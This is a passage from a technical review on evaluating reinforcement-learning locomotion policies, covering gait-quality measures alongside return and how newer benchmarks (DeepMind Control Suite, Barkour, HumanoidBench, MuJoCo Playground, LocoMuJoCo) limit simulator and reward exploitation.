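6. Include some clips with known faults, such as an upside-down cheetah, and have at least two people rate every clip.

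The raters' agreement needs a correction for chance. If two people each call 80% of clips natural, they will agree on 68% of them even if they answer at random (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Cohen's kappa makes this correction:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Observed agreement is 75%, but κ is only 0.22, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Ratings this inconsistent should not be used to choose between two policies, and numerical measures of the motion would be better.

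For HalfCheetah, the protocol produces 50 minutes of footage per algorithm at normal speed, 25 from each camera angle. Raffin and colleagues needed 80 minutes to train one SAC policy on the same task.

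## Measuring gait quality alongside return

A simulator can log much of what viewers cannot see in a video, such as motor torques and brief contacts. Researchers can use these logs to calculate gait quality, which here means measurable properties of the motion other than return.

### Formulas and the failures they detect

In the table, E is the energy the motors use, m the mass of the body, g the acceleration due to gravity, d the distance covered, and q a joint angle. Each prime marks a rate of change, so q″ is the joint's acceleration.

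| Measure | Formula | Unit | Failure it detects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of transport | E / (mgd) | none | Wasted energy |
| Joint acceleration | average size of q″ | rad/s² | Violent motion, hard landings |
| Jerk | root mean square of q‴ | rad/s³ | Abrupt changes of force |
| Command smoothness | Sm = 2/(n·f_s) · Σ Mᵢfᵢ | none | Motors that reverse rapidly |
| Foot slip | metres slid by feet on the floor / d | none | Skating |
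| Symmetry | min(T_L, T_R) / max(T_L, T_R) | none | Limping, hopping on one leg |
| Limit violations | steps at a torque or joint limit / all steps | % | Overloaded motors, joints hitting their stops |

The smoothness formula comes from Mysore and colleagues. It splits a command signal into n frequencies, where Mᵢ is the amplitude at frequency fᵢ and f_s is the number of commands per second. A lower score means smoother commands. A command that oscillates eight times a second scores four times as high as one that oscillates twice a second with the same amplitude. Halving every command halves the score, so a policy can score as smoother just by pushing less hard. A motor that pushes constantly at full force scores zero, which is one reason to count limit violations as well.

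The symmetry ratio, from *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion* (2026), compares the average time the left and right feet spend on the ground in each step. It can miss asymmetry when the legs move differently but spend equal time on the ground. *Reflex-Informed Neuromuscular Reinforcement Learning for Muscle-Driven Locomotion* (2026) instead compares the average left and right curves over a whole stride. Neither measure applies to Hopper or HalfCheetah, which have no left and right legs.

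### Two policies with equal returns

In this hypothetical example, two HalfCheetah policies each have a return of 4,900. The body has a mass of 14 kilograms, so it weighs 137 newtons. The work figures are invented.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 250 m | 270 m |
| Effort penalty | 100 | 500 |
| Return | 4,900 | 4,900 |
| Work done by motors when driving joints | 16,000 J | 56,000 J |
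| Work absorbed by motors when braking joints | 4,000 J | 44,000 J |
| Cost of transport, counting both | 0.58 | 2.70 |
| Cost of transport, driving only | 0.47 | 1.51 |
| Cost of transport, driving minus braking | 0.35 | 0.32 |

For policy A, the first cost is 20,000 / (137 × 250) = 0.58. Policy B's is more than four times as high, but it travels 20 metres farther and gains 400 points for the distance, which exactly offsets its extra effort penalty.

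The last two rows matter because published definitions of energy use differ. *TransCurriculum* (2026) sums the signed product of torque and joint speed, so braking work is subtracted from driving work. *Towards Dynamic Quadrupedal Gaits* (2025) counts only positive work, and *TACT-ful* (2026) reports mechanical power with braking added to the total. By the first definition, policy B appears slightly more efficient than A, but that would be right only if the motors could store and reuse all the braking energy. None of the three definitions includes the heat a motor produces when it holds a joint still under load, which draws current but does no mechanical work.

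Cost of transport also depends on speed, so a comparison should state the speed. Earlier research cited in *LoComposition* (2026) found that the more energy-efficient gait for quadrupeds is walking at low speeds and trotting at intermediate speeds. Falls should be reported separately. In *From LLM-Generated Specifications to Learned Quadruped Locomotion* (2026), the calculation stops when the robot falls, so a policy could get a low cost of transport by moving efficiently for two seconds and then falling.

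### Smoothness on Ant and on a drone

Mysore and colleagues measured return and smoothness (Sm) on standard tasks. They trained 11 policies per algorithm, with and without a penalty called CAPS, which discourages different commands at successive steps or in similar states. These are their averages for Ant, with Sm multiplied by 1,000.

| Algorithm | Return | Return with CAPS | Sm | Sm with CAPS |
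|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 3,366 | 4,209 | 6.53 | 6.11 |
| TD3 | 3,088 | 3,872 | 9.09 | 7.89 |
| PPO | 3,735 | 4,257 | 6.09 | 1.60 |

With CAPS, SAC and PPO had nearly equal returns, but SAC's smoothness score was almost four times as high. The returns varied a lot between policies, so they may not be as equal as they look. Even so, the difference in smoothness is much larger than one would expect from the returns.

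The controllers that used less power on their drone were also much smoother. An earlier learned controller drew 22.9 amps in flight and had a smoothness score of 4.3 (again in thousandths), while controllers trained with CAPS drew 4.9 amps and scored 0.16. The CAPS controllers followed the pilot's commands less accurately, with an average error of 9.3 degrees per second instead of 5.2, but Mysore and colleagues considered this acceptable.

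Smoothness in simulation only roughly predicted smoothness in flight. Policies trained with only the half of CAPS that discourages changes between successive commands scored 0.056 in simulation, compared with 0.29 for a conventional controller (lower is smoother). In flight, the policies scored 1.10 and the conventional controller scored 0.40. A simulated gait measure can therefore rank two controllers wrongly, just as a simulated return can.

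Making a policy smoother sometimes lowers its return. *Benchmarking Smoothness and Reducing High-Frequency Oscillations in Continuous Control Policies* (Christmann, 2024) reports that the best method improved smoothness by 26.8% and lowered performance by at most 2.8%. In *DAMPER*, smoothing TD3's policies on Hopper cut their oscillation score from 3.06 to 0.24 but lowered their return. A table that lists only returns would rank the smoother policies lower and omit their gain in smoothness.

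### Few explicit calls

Few researchers seem to have explicitly asked for gait measures to be reported alongside returns. Mysore and colleagues come close when they call a controller's behaviour crucial to its usefulness and complain that "work studying the fundamental behavior of RL-based controllers is limited", but they don't propose a reporting rule.

Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020), in *Learning to Locomote*, studied how task design choices, such as starting poses, survival bonuses and torque limits, affect what a policy learns. They describe earlier experiments in which Farzad Abdolhosseini multiplied the torque limits by factors from 0.6 to 1.6, and higher limits led to higher returns. Reda and colleagues warn that high limits also encourage unnatural motion. This is a good reason to measure motion separately from return, but they don't ask for that, and their own results are mostly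 returns.

The wording in 2026 is a little more direct. *DAMPER* warns that "high episodic return does not imply a well-behaved control signal" and reports both. *Flow-Matched Motion Priors* (2026), on learning from demonstrations, cautions that a score "must therefore be interpreted alongside gait metrics". Both statements concern how to read the paper's own results and are not proposals for the field. Most papers that report such measures are about smoothness, energy or gait, which gave the researchers a reason to measure them anyway.

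Energy use should be reported separately even when the reward includes an energy penalty. *ECO* (2026) observes that such penalties often do little to reduce excessive torque, because researchers keep them small to avoid disturbing the main task. *Learning to Walk With Less* (2025) found that its baseline followed speed commands at the expense of motion quality, since speed was the largest term in the reward. In both cases, the return includes the penalty but does not show how much energy the robot used.

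### How stable is a gait measure?

*PhySA*, also the source of one of the cross-engine tests, shows how unreliable an improvement in gait quality can be. The method trains a simulated Humanoid with PPO and adjusts the penalties on its joints between training phases. The table compares the method's average joint acceleration with that of the baseline, which is Prompt2Policy in the MuJoCo runs.

| Test | Training runs | Change in joint acceleration | p-value |
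|---|---|---|---|
| MuJoCo, one long training chain | 1 | −59.5% | – |
| MuJoCo, trained from scratch | 3 | −7.2% | 0.45 |
| Isaac Lab, same humanoid | 3 | −2.2% | 0.71 |
| Isaac Lab, smoothness term × 50 | 5 | −1.0% | 0.91 |
| Isaac Lab, smoothness term × 60 | 5 | −1.1% | 0.87 |
| Simulated Unitree G1 | 3 | −1.7% | not significant |

The three MuJoCo replications started from scratch, while the long chain continued from earlier checkpoints, so the replications were not exact repeats. Even so, the 59.5% can't be taken as the method's usual effect. The other rows don't show that the effect is zero either, because three to five runs can detect only large effects.

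The G1 experiment also had to be corrected. In the first attempt, the survival bonus required a torso height of 1.1 metres, copied from the Humanoid, but the G1 stands at only 0.79 metres, so it never received the bonus. Its joint acceleration was 3.4% higher than the baseline's.

Part of the instability comes from the physics engine. *PhySA* reports that joint acceleration rose almost fivefold in a MuJoCo experiment with physics steps of 1/60 of a second and the same number of commands per second. The normal setting uses several smaller steps per command, which average out brief spikes of force at contact. The researchers had retrained the policies, so some of the increase may reflect real changes in motion, but an acceleration figure is hard to interpret without the time step.

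The policies also achieved smoothness in an odd way, by moving a few joints and holding the rest almost still, with 93% of commands at a limit. In the main run, mechanical power fell by 43%, but torque rose by 6% in a replay. Real motors might therefore have run slightly hotter despite the lower power.

The policies also did not walk for long. After 2.6 million training steps, their joint acceleration was 26% lower than plain PPO's, a significant difference over three seeds, but they fell after an average of 74 timesteps (about one second), compared with 127 (about two seconds) for plain PPO. Policies trained with Eureka, a method in which a language model writes the reward, had the highest return in the same comparison, 879, but did not learn to walk forward. With more training, they moved their legs in place and finished within three millimetres of where they began. Their cost of transport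 would be very large, because it is calculated by dividing by the distance travelled, which is almost zero.

Appearance would not have been a good substitute for measuring acceleration, because four vision-language models rated jerkier clips higher, with an average correlation of 0.66. The clips came from two training methods, so some of this correlation may reflect other differences between the methods.

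### Limit cycles in simulation and on a robot

Averages also discard the shape of a movement. A plot of a steady walker's knee angle against its hip angle traces nearly the same closed loop with each stride. In dynamical systems theory, this loop is a stable limit cycle if the motion returns to it after a small disturbance. After a light push, for example, the walker may leave the loop but will return to it a few strides later.

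Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Booster Lab*, used such loops to compare a simulator with a robot, though they use the term more loosely, for the path of the joint angles over one gait cycle. They trained a policy for the Booster T1 humanoid in Isaac Lab, then recorded the hip and knee angles in MuJoCo and on the real robot as it walked at 0.6 metres per second and ran at 2.0. The simulated and real loops had similar shapes at both speeds.

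This is stronger evidence of transfer than matching average speeds, because the legs also moved in much the same way. But Chen and colleagues compared the loops by eye, without measuring the difference. They also show no loops from a policy that transferred badly, so it is hard to tell how much similarity to expect. A useful measure would be the average distance in degrees between the two loops at matching points in the stride.

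A plot of one joint angle against another should be accompanied by the stride time, since the plot has no time axis and a slower robot could trace the same loop. Joint angles also don't show whether the feet slip, which happened in the quadruped trials of Mouret and colleagues.

### Objections to gait measures

The timestep experiment supports the general objection that these measures come from the same engine whose errors they are supposed to reveal. Foot slip, hard landings and time on the ground all depend on how the engine computes contact. In *Energy-Efficient Quadruped Locomotion with Compliant Feet* (2026), simulated robots used the least energy per metre with feet of intermediate stiffness, so an error in the simulated foot stiffness would also make the energy figure wrong. Command smoothness is less affected by engine errors because it comes from the policy's output, though that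 output still depends on simulated readings.

Researchers can also optimise a gait measure until it stops being informative. For example, a motionless robot has no jerk, no foot slip and perfect symmetry. Chen and colleagues penalised energy use, joint acceleration, changes in command, foot slip and joint-limit violations during training. These penalties are sensible when the aim is a working robot, but gait measures, like stress tests, are fairer tests when they are left out of training.

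There is also no single best gait to measure against. *Learning optimal gaits and styles for terrain-adaptive quadruped locomotion* (2026) trained separate policies to choose among gaits according to different criteria, such as power, contact force or speed accuracy. Policies trained to maximise quantities that are normally minimised often chose to pronk, or jump off all four feet at once. Pronking would therefore score badly on several measures, even on terrain where jumping was the right choice. *ROOT* (2026), which reports seven gait measures, similarly notes that a higher or lower stepping frequency is not in itself evidence of a better gait.

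These objections are good reasons not to rank policies by small differences in one measure, or by a single composite score like RoboGauge's without showing its parts. They are much weaker reasons not to use the measures as warnings. A policy that reverses its motors at nearly every step, as the bang-bang policies can, is a risk to a real robot whatever the simulated floor is like.

### A minimal reporting table

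A paper that reports returns on a locomotion task could add the following for each algorithm.

| Quantity | Details to state |
|---|---|
| Return, with the survival bonus shown separately | Version of the task |
| Distance and average speed | Length of the episode |
| Share of episodes without a fall | Number of episodes |
| Cost of transport | Whether braking counts as a cost |
| Command smoothness | Formula and commands per second |
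| Foot slip per metre | Force that counts as contact |
| Share of steps at a torque or joint limit | The limits |
| Joint acceleration | Physics time step, and the result with half that step |

Papers should state their formula for smoothness because even those that use the same kind of measure report it on different scales. Mysore and colleagues report 0.009 for plain TD3 on Ant, while *DAMPER*, which cites their measure, reports 2.04.

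Each entry should give the median and range over at least ten seeds, since a single run can mislead as badly as *PhySA*'s did. The table should also mark every quantity the reward penalised. Symmetry is worth adding for Walker2d and Humanoid, with a note if the task gives the body a reason to move unevenly. Researchers can compute all of these numbers from the episodes they already run to measure return, except the joint acceleration at half the time step, which needs a few extra rollouts.

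## Newer locomotion benchmarks and what they changed

Reporting gait measures alongside the return tells readers more about a policy, but it doesn't change what training rewards. Since 2017, several groups have changed the tasks, mostly to rule out particular ways of scoring well without controlling the body well.

### Bounded rewards in the DeepMind Control Suite

Tassa, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *DeepMind Control Suite*, kept MuJoCo and most of the Gym bodies but rewrote the rewards. As on the suite's Hopper, the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1 and no return can exceed 1,000. For the cheetah, the reward is

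r(v) = max(0, min(v/10, 1)),

where v is the forward speed in metres per second. Running faster than 10 metres per second earns nothing extra, so a cheetah as fast as SAC's HalfCheetah, which averaged at least 11.5, would gain nothing from the last 1.5. Below the cap, the reward still depends only on speed. An engine artefact that adds one metre per second adds 100 points, a tenth of the maximum. As in HalfCheetah, posture doesn't count, so sliding along on its back at 10 metres per second would earn the cheetah a perfect score.

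Many of the other rewards use a function called tolerance, which equals 1 when a quantity is inside its target range. Outside that range it falls smoothly, reaching a chosen value at a chosen distance called the margin. Designers can multiply several of these terms together. Suppose a walking reward multiplies a posture term by a speed term, and the speed term has a target of at least one metre per second, a margin of one metre per second and a value of 0.1 at the margin. A body that stands still then earns at most 100 out of 1,000. Gym's Humanoid adds its survival bonus instead of multiplying by it, so a motionless body can earn 5,000.

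In DeepMind's Hopper, episodes continue after a fall and the robot starts in a random configuration, so a good policy has to get up as well as hop. This makes the score a better measure of control competence, but it also makes the task much harder. Voelcker and colleagues, who found that the two Hoppers rank algorithms differently, noted in 2024 that some recent algorithms scored at most about 500 on DeepMind's version.

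Tassa and colleagues tested their tasks for exploits. They ran several learning algorithms on every task and revised the design until they were satisfied that the physics was stable and "non-exploitable". They cite Karl Sims, who evolved virtual creatures in the 1990s and warned that any bug that leaks energy will "inevitably be discovered and exploited". But they decided for themselves when a task passed, and they only had the algorithms available in 2017. A stronger search may find rarer exploits. According to *dm_control* (2020), a later description of the software, the tasks are not meant to be modified. This keeps scores comparable over the years, but it also preserves any exploit that newer algorithms discover.

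The DeepMind Control Suite places few demands on how a body moves. Tassa and colleagues accept a humanoid that runs backwards or sideways. Seyde and colleagues found that bang-bang policies, which use only extreme actions, did about as well as ordinary ones on most of the suite's tasks they tested.

### Another engine and heavier bodies

OpenAI released Roboschool in 2017 as a free alternative to MuJoCo, which then required a paid licence. It rebuilt the Gym bodies in the Bullet engine and made some of them heavier. The heavier Ant usually has to keep two or more legs on the ground, which discourages light, bouncing gaits. The Humanoid's reward penalised energy use more realistically, based on torque times joint speed. In one task the humanoid chases a flag that keeps moving, and in a harder version flying cubes knock it over and it has to get up. OpenAI later retired Roboschool and pointed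 users to the similar PyBullet tasks.

Roboschool's score is still an open-ended sum of progress and a bonus for staying up, minus penalties. The changes seem to have been aimed at realistic motion, not made in response to a test for exploits. Moving a benchmark to Bullet also doesn't prevent simulator exploitation, because a policy trained and scored in Bullet can exploit Bullet's errors. And since the body, the reward and the engine all changed together, nobody can tell which explains a difference between an algorithm's returns on Gym's Ant and on Roboschool's.

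### A timed obstacle course

Caluwaerts, Iscen and colleagues (2023), in *Barkour*, went further and built a course for real robots, modelled on dog agility competitions. In an area five metres square, a quadruped starts on a table, weaves between poles, climbs over an A-shaped ramp with 30-degree slopes, jumps over a half-metre board and ends on a second table. The score is

1 − 0.01 × (full seconds over the time limit) − 0.1 × (obstacles failed or skipped).

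The time limit is about 10.6 seconds, the course's nominal length of 18 metres divided by a target speed of 1.69 metres per second. The robot trained in simulation and ran the course without further training.

| Controller | Runs | Average score | Average time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate policies for each skill | 71 | 0.77 | 24.6 |
| One network that imitates them | 19 | 0.73 | 25.8 |
| Two small dogs | – | 1.00 | 9.0 |

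These scores are informative because they were measured on a real floor, ramp and board. Caluwaerts and colleagues list "not easily exploitable" among the requirements for a good benchmark, but under their formula a robot that walked straight from the first table to the second would still score 0.70, losing only 0.3 for the three obstacles it skipped. Even if the tables stood at opposite corners, they would be 7.1 metres apart, and the robot could cover that distance within the time limit at its average speed of 0.74 metres per second if the way were clear.

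The real robot touched the jump board in 40 of the 71 runs and scored about 0.73 in those. Weaving between the poles and climbing the ramp therefore earned it only about 0.03 more than walking across the floor would have. Its 25 complete runs averaged 0.87, so the score does reward finishing the course. Either penalizing skipped obstacles more heavily or publishing the number of obstacles completed would fix most of the problem.

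The score depends on the robot's body as well as its controller. Dogs bend their spines to pass between the poles, but this robot is stiff and wide, so it has to turn sideways. A team could therefore raise its score by building a narrower robot.

### Many tasks for one humanoid

A simulated benchmark can cover far more skills than a course in a laboratory. In *HumanoidBench*, Sferrazza, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested a Unitree H1 humanoid with two five-fingered hands on 12 locomotion and 15 manipulation tasks in MuJoCo. They trained DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and SAC for about 48 hours per task, and PPO on four of the tasks. All four algorithms stayed below the success threshold on most tasks.

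Part of the difficulty came from the hands, which add 42 motors to the body's 19 although walking barely needs them. When Sferrazza and colleagues held the hand commands at zero, the algorithms learned the walking task significantly faster. A low score on the full walking task may therefore reflect poor exploration with many irrelevant motors rather than poor balance.

The walking reward multiplies terms for posture, effort and speed, as the DeepMind rewards do. The stated goal is a speed close to one metre per second, but any higher speed earns the full reward. The effort term never falls below 0.8, so even the largest commands reduce the reward by at most a fifth.

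Other tasks add their own reward terms, and these again let a robot collect reward by standing still, as in Humanoid. When the robot has to walk through a forest of thin poles, half of the reward is for stable posture, so standing still can earn nearly 500 out of 1,000. When it has to touch a point with its left hand, it gets 5 per step for keeping its pelvis upright, 5 more if the hand is within a metre of the point, and another 10 if the hand is within five centimetres. A robot that stands upright and never moves its hand collects about 5,000, or 10,000 if the point is within a metre of the hand.

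Sferrazza and colleagues describe how their simulated robot behaved, although they did not set out to test resistance to exploitation. On the hurdles task, a collision cuts the reward by 90%. The robot still ran into the hurdle, in a pose that kept it stable enough for the episode to continue, and never learned to jump. On a task that required swinging around a high bar, it held on to avoid ending the episode and struggled to complete the swing. They left transfer to real robots for future work.

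Learning algorithms soon got better at these tasks. In *FastTD3*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) solved a range of them in under three hours on one graphics processor. They ran the older algorithm TD3 on many simulated robots at once and learned from batches of 32,768 steps, with a network that predicts the whole distribution of future reward instead of its average. They compared the average of three runs with published learning curves for DreamerV3, SAC and TD-MPC2, so differences in computing set-up account for some of the gap between the algorithms. Fourteen months after the benchmark appeared, more parallel simulation and careful tuning had overcome much of what had looked like a limit of learned control.

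### Velocity commands and robot models

Zakka, Tabanpour and colleagues (2025) based the locomotion tasks in *MuJoCo Playground* on robots that people can buy or build, including the Unitree Go1 quadruped and the Unitree G1 and Booster T1 humanoids. Policies learn to follow joystick-style commands for forward speed, sideways speed and turning rate.

Policies for four of the robots walked on real floors without further training, and the Go1 also did handstands and got up after falls. Zakka and colleagues report the walking in words and videos, but they count trials for robot arms. For example, one policy picked up a small block in all 12 attempts. Without such counts for walking, another team can't show that its policy walks better. It can still compare simulated returns, but the hardware trials were supposed to provide a better measure than those.

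The main safeguard against reward exploitation is repeated retraining. Zakka and colleagues observe that reinforcement learning finds policies that obtain reward but whose behaviour is "often irregular in unexpected ways". They respond by training in minutes, looking at the robot, correcting the reward and training again. This catches faults that a person can see, as long as the person has the robot.

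### One reward, two gaits

Seo and colleagues also found that PPO and FastTD3 produced noticeably different gaits when trained with the same reward on a simulated G1 in Playground. They then increased the penalties in the reward until FastTD3 walked well, and trained PPO on the new reward.

| | Reward tuned for PPO | Reward tuned for FastTD3 |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | Natural walk | Slow training, walks too slowly |
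| FastTD3 | Abrupt arm movements, unfit for a robot | Smooth, stable walk |

They suggest that people have usually tuned such rewards with PPO, adding penalties until PPO's particular faults disappeared. A different algorithm has different faults, which those penalties don't cover. They conclude that the usual metric, episode return, "may not capture the practical usefulness of learned policies".

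The evidence is thin because it comes from one simulated robot and two algorithms, and because Seo and colleagues judged the gaits by eye without measuring smoothness or energy use. Their explanation is a hypothesis. They ran a FastTD3 policy on a real Booster T1, but with its arms fixed, so that trial did not test the arm movements. A later paper, *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025), extends the method to all the joints of the G1 and T1, with rough terrain and pushes every one to three seconds.

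If the explanation is right, it undermines the argument that benchmarks are fair because every algorithm gets the same task. A shared reward favours the algorithm its designers used to tune it. But if each team tunes its own reward, the returns are no longer comparable. One option is to give every team the same goal, let each tune its own reward for the same number of hours, and then compare the policies on speed error, falls and gait measures that no team used in training.

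### Reference motions

Imitation avoids much of this tuning because the designer supplies an example of good movement instead of a list of penalties. *LocoMuJoCo* (Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues, 2026) describes the current version of a benchmark that first appeared in 2023. This version includes nine humanoid robots, three human skeletons and four quadrupeds, along with recorded human movements that software adapts to each humanoid.

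The benchmark measures the distance between the policy's motion and the recording in three ways. The Euclidean measure compares them moment by moment and averages the differences. Dynamic time warping first stretches or compresses time to line the two up, then adds the differences. The Fréchet distance aligns them in a similar way but uses only the largest difference.

Suppose the recorded knee angles are 10, 20, 30, 20, 10 and 10 degrees, and the policy's are 10, 10, 20, 30, 20 and 10. The policy makes the right movement one step late. The Euclidean measure is 6.7 degrees, while the other two measures are zero. The delay may not matter in a dance, but it could matter a great deal for a robot that has to put its foot down before it tips over.

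Measuring how closely a robot imitates a reference movement can reveal differences that survival time does not. Al-Hafez and colleagues trained PPO, SAC and TD3 to imitate 13 movements on a simulated H1 robot, with five seeds for each. All three kept the robot going for about 900 to 925 of 1,000 steps, but their returns were about 1,530, 1,260 and 1,080, respectively. PPO scored highest here, whereas SAC far outscored it on most of the Gym tasks in Raffin and colleagues' comparison. All three algorithms used the same settings file, which may have suited PPO best.

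For the two robots with hardware support, Al-Hafez and colleagues report results from one algorithm, SuperMimic, which learns a model of the physics. One policy per robot imitated 40 long recordings. The AgiBot X2 Ultra policy earned 78% of the highest possible reward and the G1 policy 67%, although both completed more than 99% of the frames. Training included pushes and varied friction but the test did not, so a policy could score well and still fall when pushed. Al-Hafez and colleagues therefore say that the test measures tracking quality and not robustness.

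The benchmark runs on three backends, but all of them are versions of MuJoCo, so agreement between them is weak evidence that the simulated physics is accurate. The hardware evidence is a 43-second dance by a real X2 Ultra robot, which is compared with the simulation in pictures but not scored. The robot ran a separate policy trained on a different set of movements. Al-Hafez and colleagues report no test for exploitation.

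### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it prevents | Cost | How a poor controller can still score well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded reward | Gains from extreme speed | No way to rank policies above the cap | Exploit an artefact below the cap |
| Velocity commands | Any gain from going faster than asked | Training over many commands, and penalties to tune | Stand still when the command is slow |
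| Reference motion | Gaits that look nothing like the example | Recordings, and adapting them to each robot | Copy the motion but have no way to recover from a push |
| Engine kept out of training | Reliance on one engine's errors | Rebuilding and matching the robot | Exploit an error that both engines share |
| Required hardware runs | Reliance on any engine's errors | Robots, repairs and staff time | Skip hard obstacles, or report only the best runs |

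The reward a policy can earn by standing still depends on the commands in the test. Under the ANYmal reward described earlier, exp(−error²/σ), with σ = 0.25, a motionless robot earns 70% of the maximum speed reward when the command is 0.3 metres per second and 2% when it is 1 metre per second. A robot that never took a step would therefore average a fairly good score on a test with mostly slow commands. Reporting the error separately for each commanded speed would reveal this and takes no extra effort.

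Reference motions recorded from people have to be adapted to a robot's different proportions, and the result is only approximate. When Al-Hafez and colleagues fitted a human body model to the G1, the average mismatch at 15 points on the body fell from 11.2 centimetres to 2.2. A policy that copies the adapted motion perfectly also copies any errors in the adaptation, and a gait that suited the robot better would lose points.

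Bounded rewards, velocity commands and reference motions all change what training maximises, so they prevent only the faults their designers thought of. A test in another physics engine or on a robot can also reveal faults that nobody anticipated, if developers don't tune their policies on it. That is hard to avoid. Wu and colleagues used RoboGauge scores to refine their own controller, and Caluwaerts and colleagues made about 3,600 attempts, covering some 60 kilometres, while developing the Barkour course and its controllers. A new arrangement of obstacles would be a fairer test. The Barkour team showed that their single network could complete a new arrangement, but they did not report a score for it.

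The easiest useful combination to run is probably a velocity-command task on a model of a real robot, with the final score taken in a physics engine the developers have not used and under pushes they have not seen. Occasional hardware runs could check whether that score ranks policies correctly. None of the benchmarks described here requires all of this.

### What algorithm papers use now

Recent papers suggest that researchers rely less on the old tasks but still use them. *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses 27 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite and 10 hand tasks from MyoSuite, which simulates human muscles. *V-Simba* (2026), on learning from images, calls the Control Suite a standard benchmark but drops its easy tasks and keeps 18 harder ones. *DAMPER* and *Dynamics Are Learned, Not Told*, both from 2026, still use Gym bodies such as Hopper.

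Papers closer to robotics have mostly moved to models of real machines. Jia and colleagues tested their training system on robots such as the Go2 and G1, and they list Isaac Gym, Isaac Lab, Playground and Genesis among the systems that made large-scale parallel simulation standard. Playground also includes most of the Control Suite, but only as entry-level tasks for learning the software.

A handful of papers can't show how common each benchmark is, but their use divides fairly clearly by purpose. Researchers who want to deploy a walking robot train on a model of that robot. Those who compare learning algorithms have adopted the newer rewards, but they often still use simulated bodies that nobody has built, so they can't check those results on hardware.

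HumanoidBench had 27 tasks when it appeared, *TDMPBC* (2025) describes it as having 31, and Seo and colleagues plot results for 39. An average score on HumanoidBench therefore means little unless the paper reporting it lists the tasks included.
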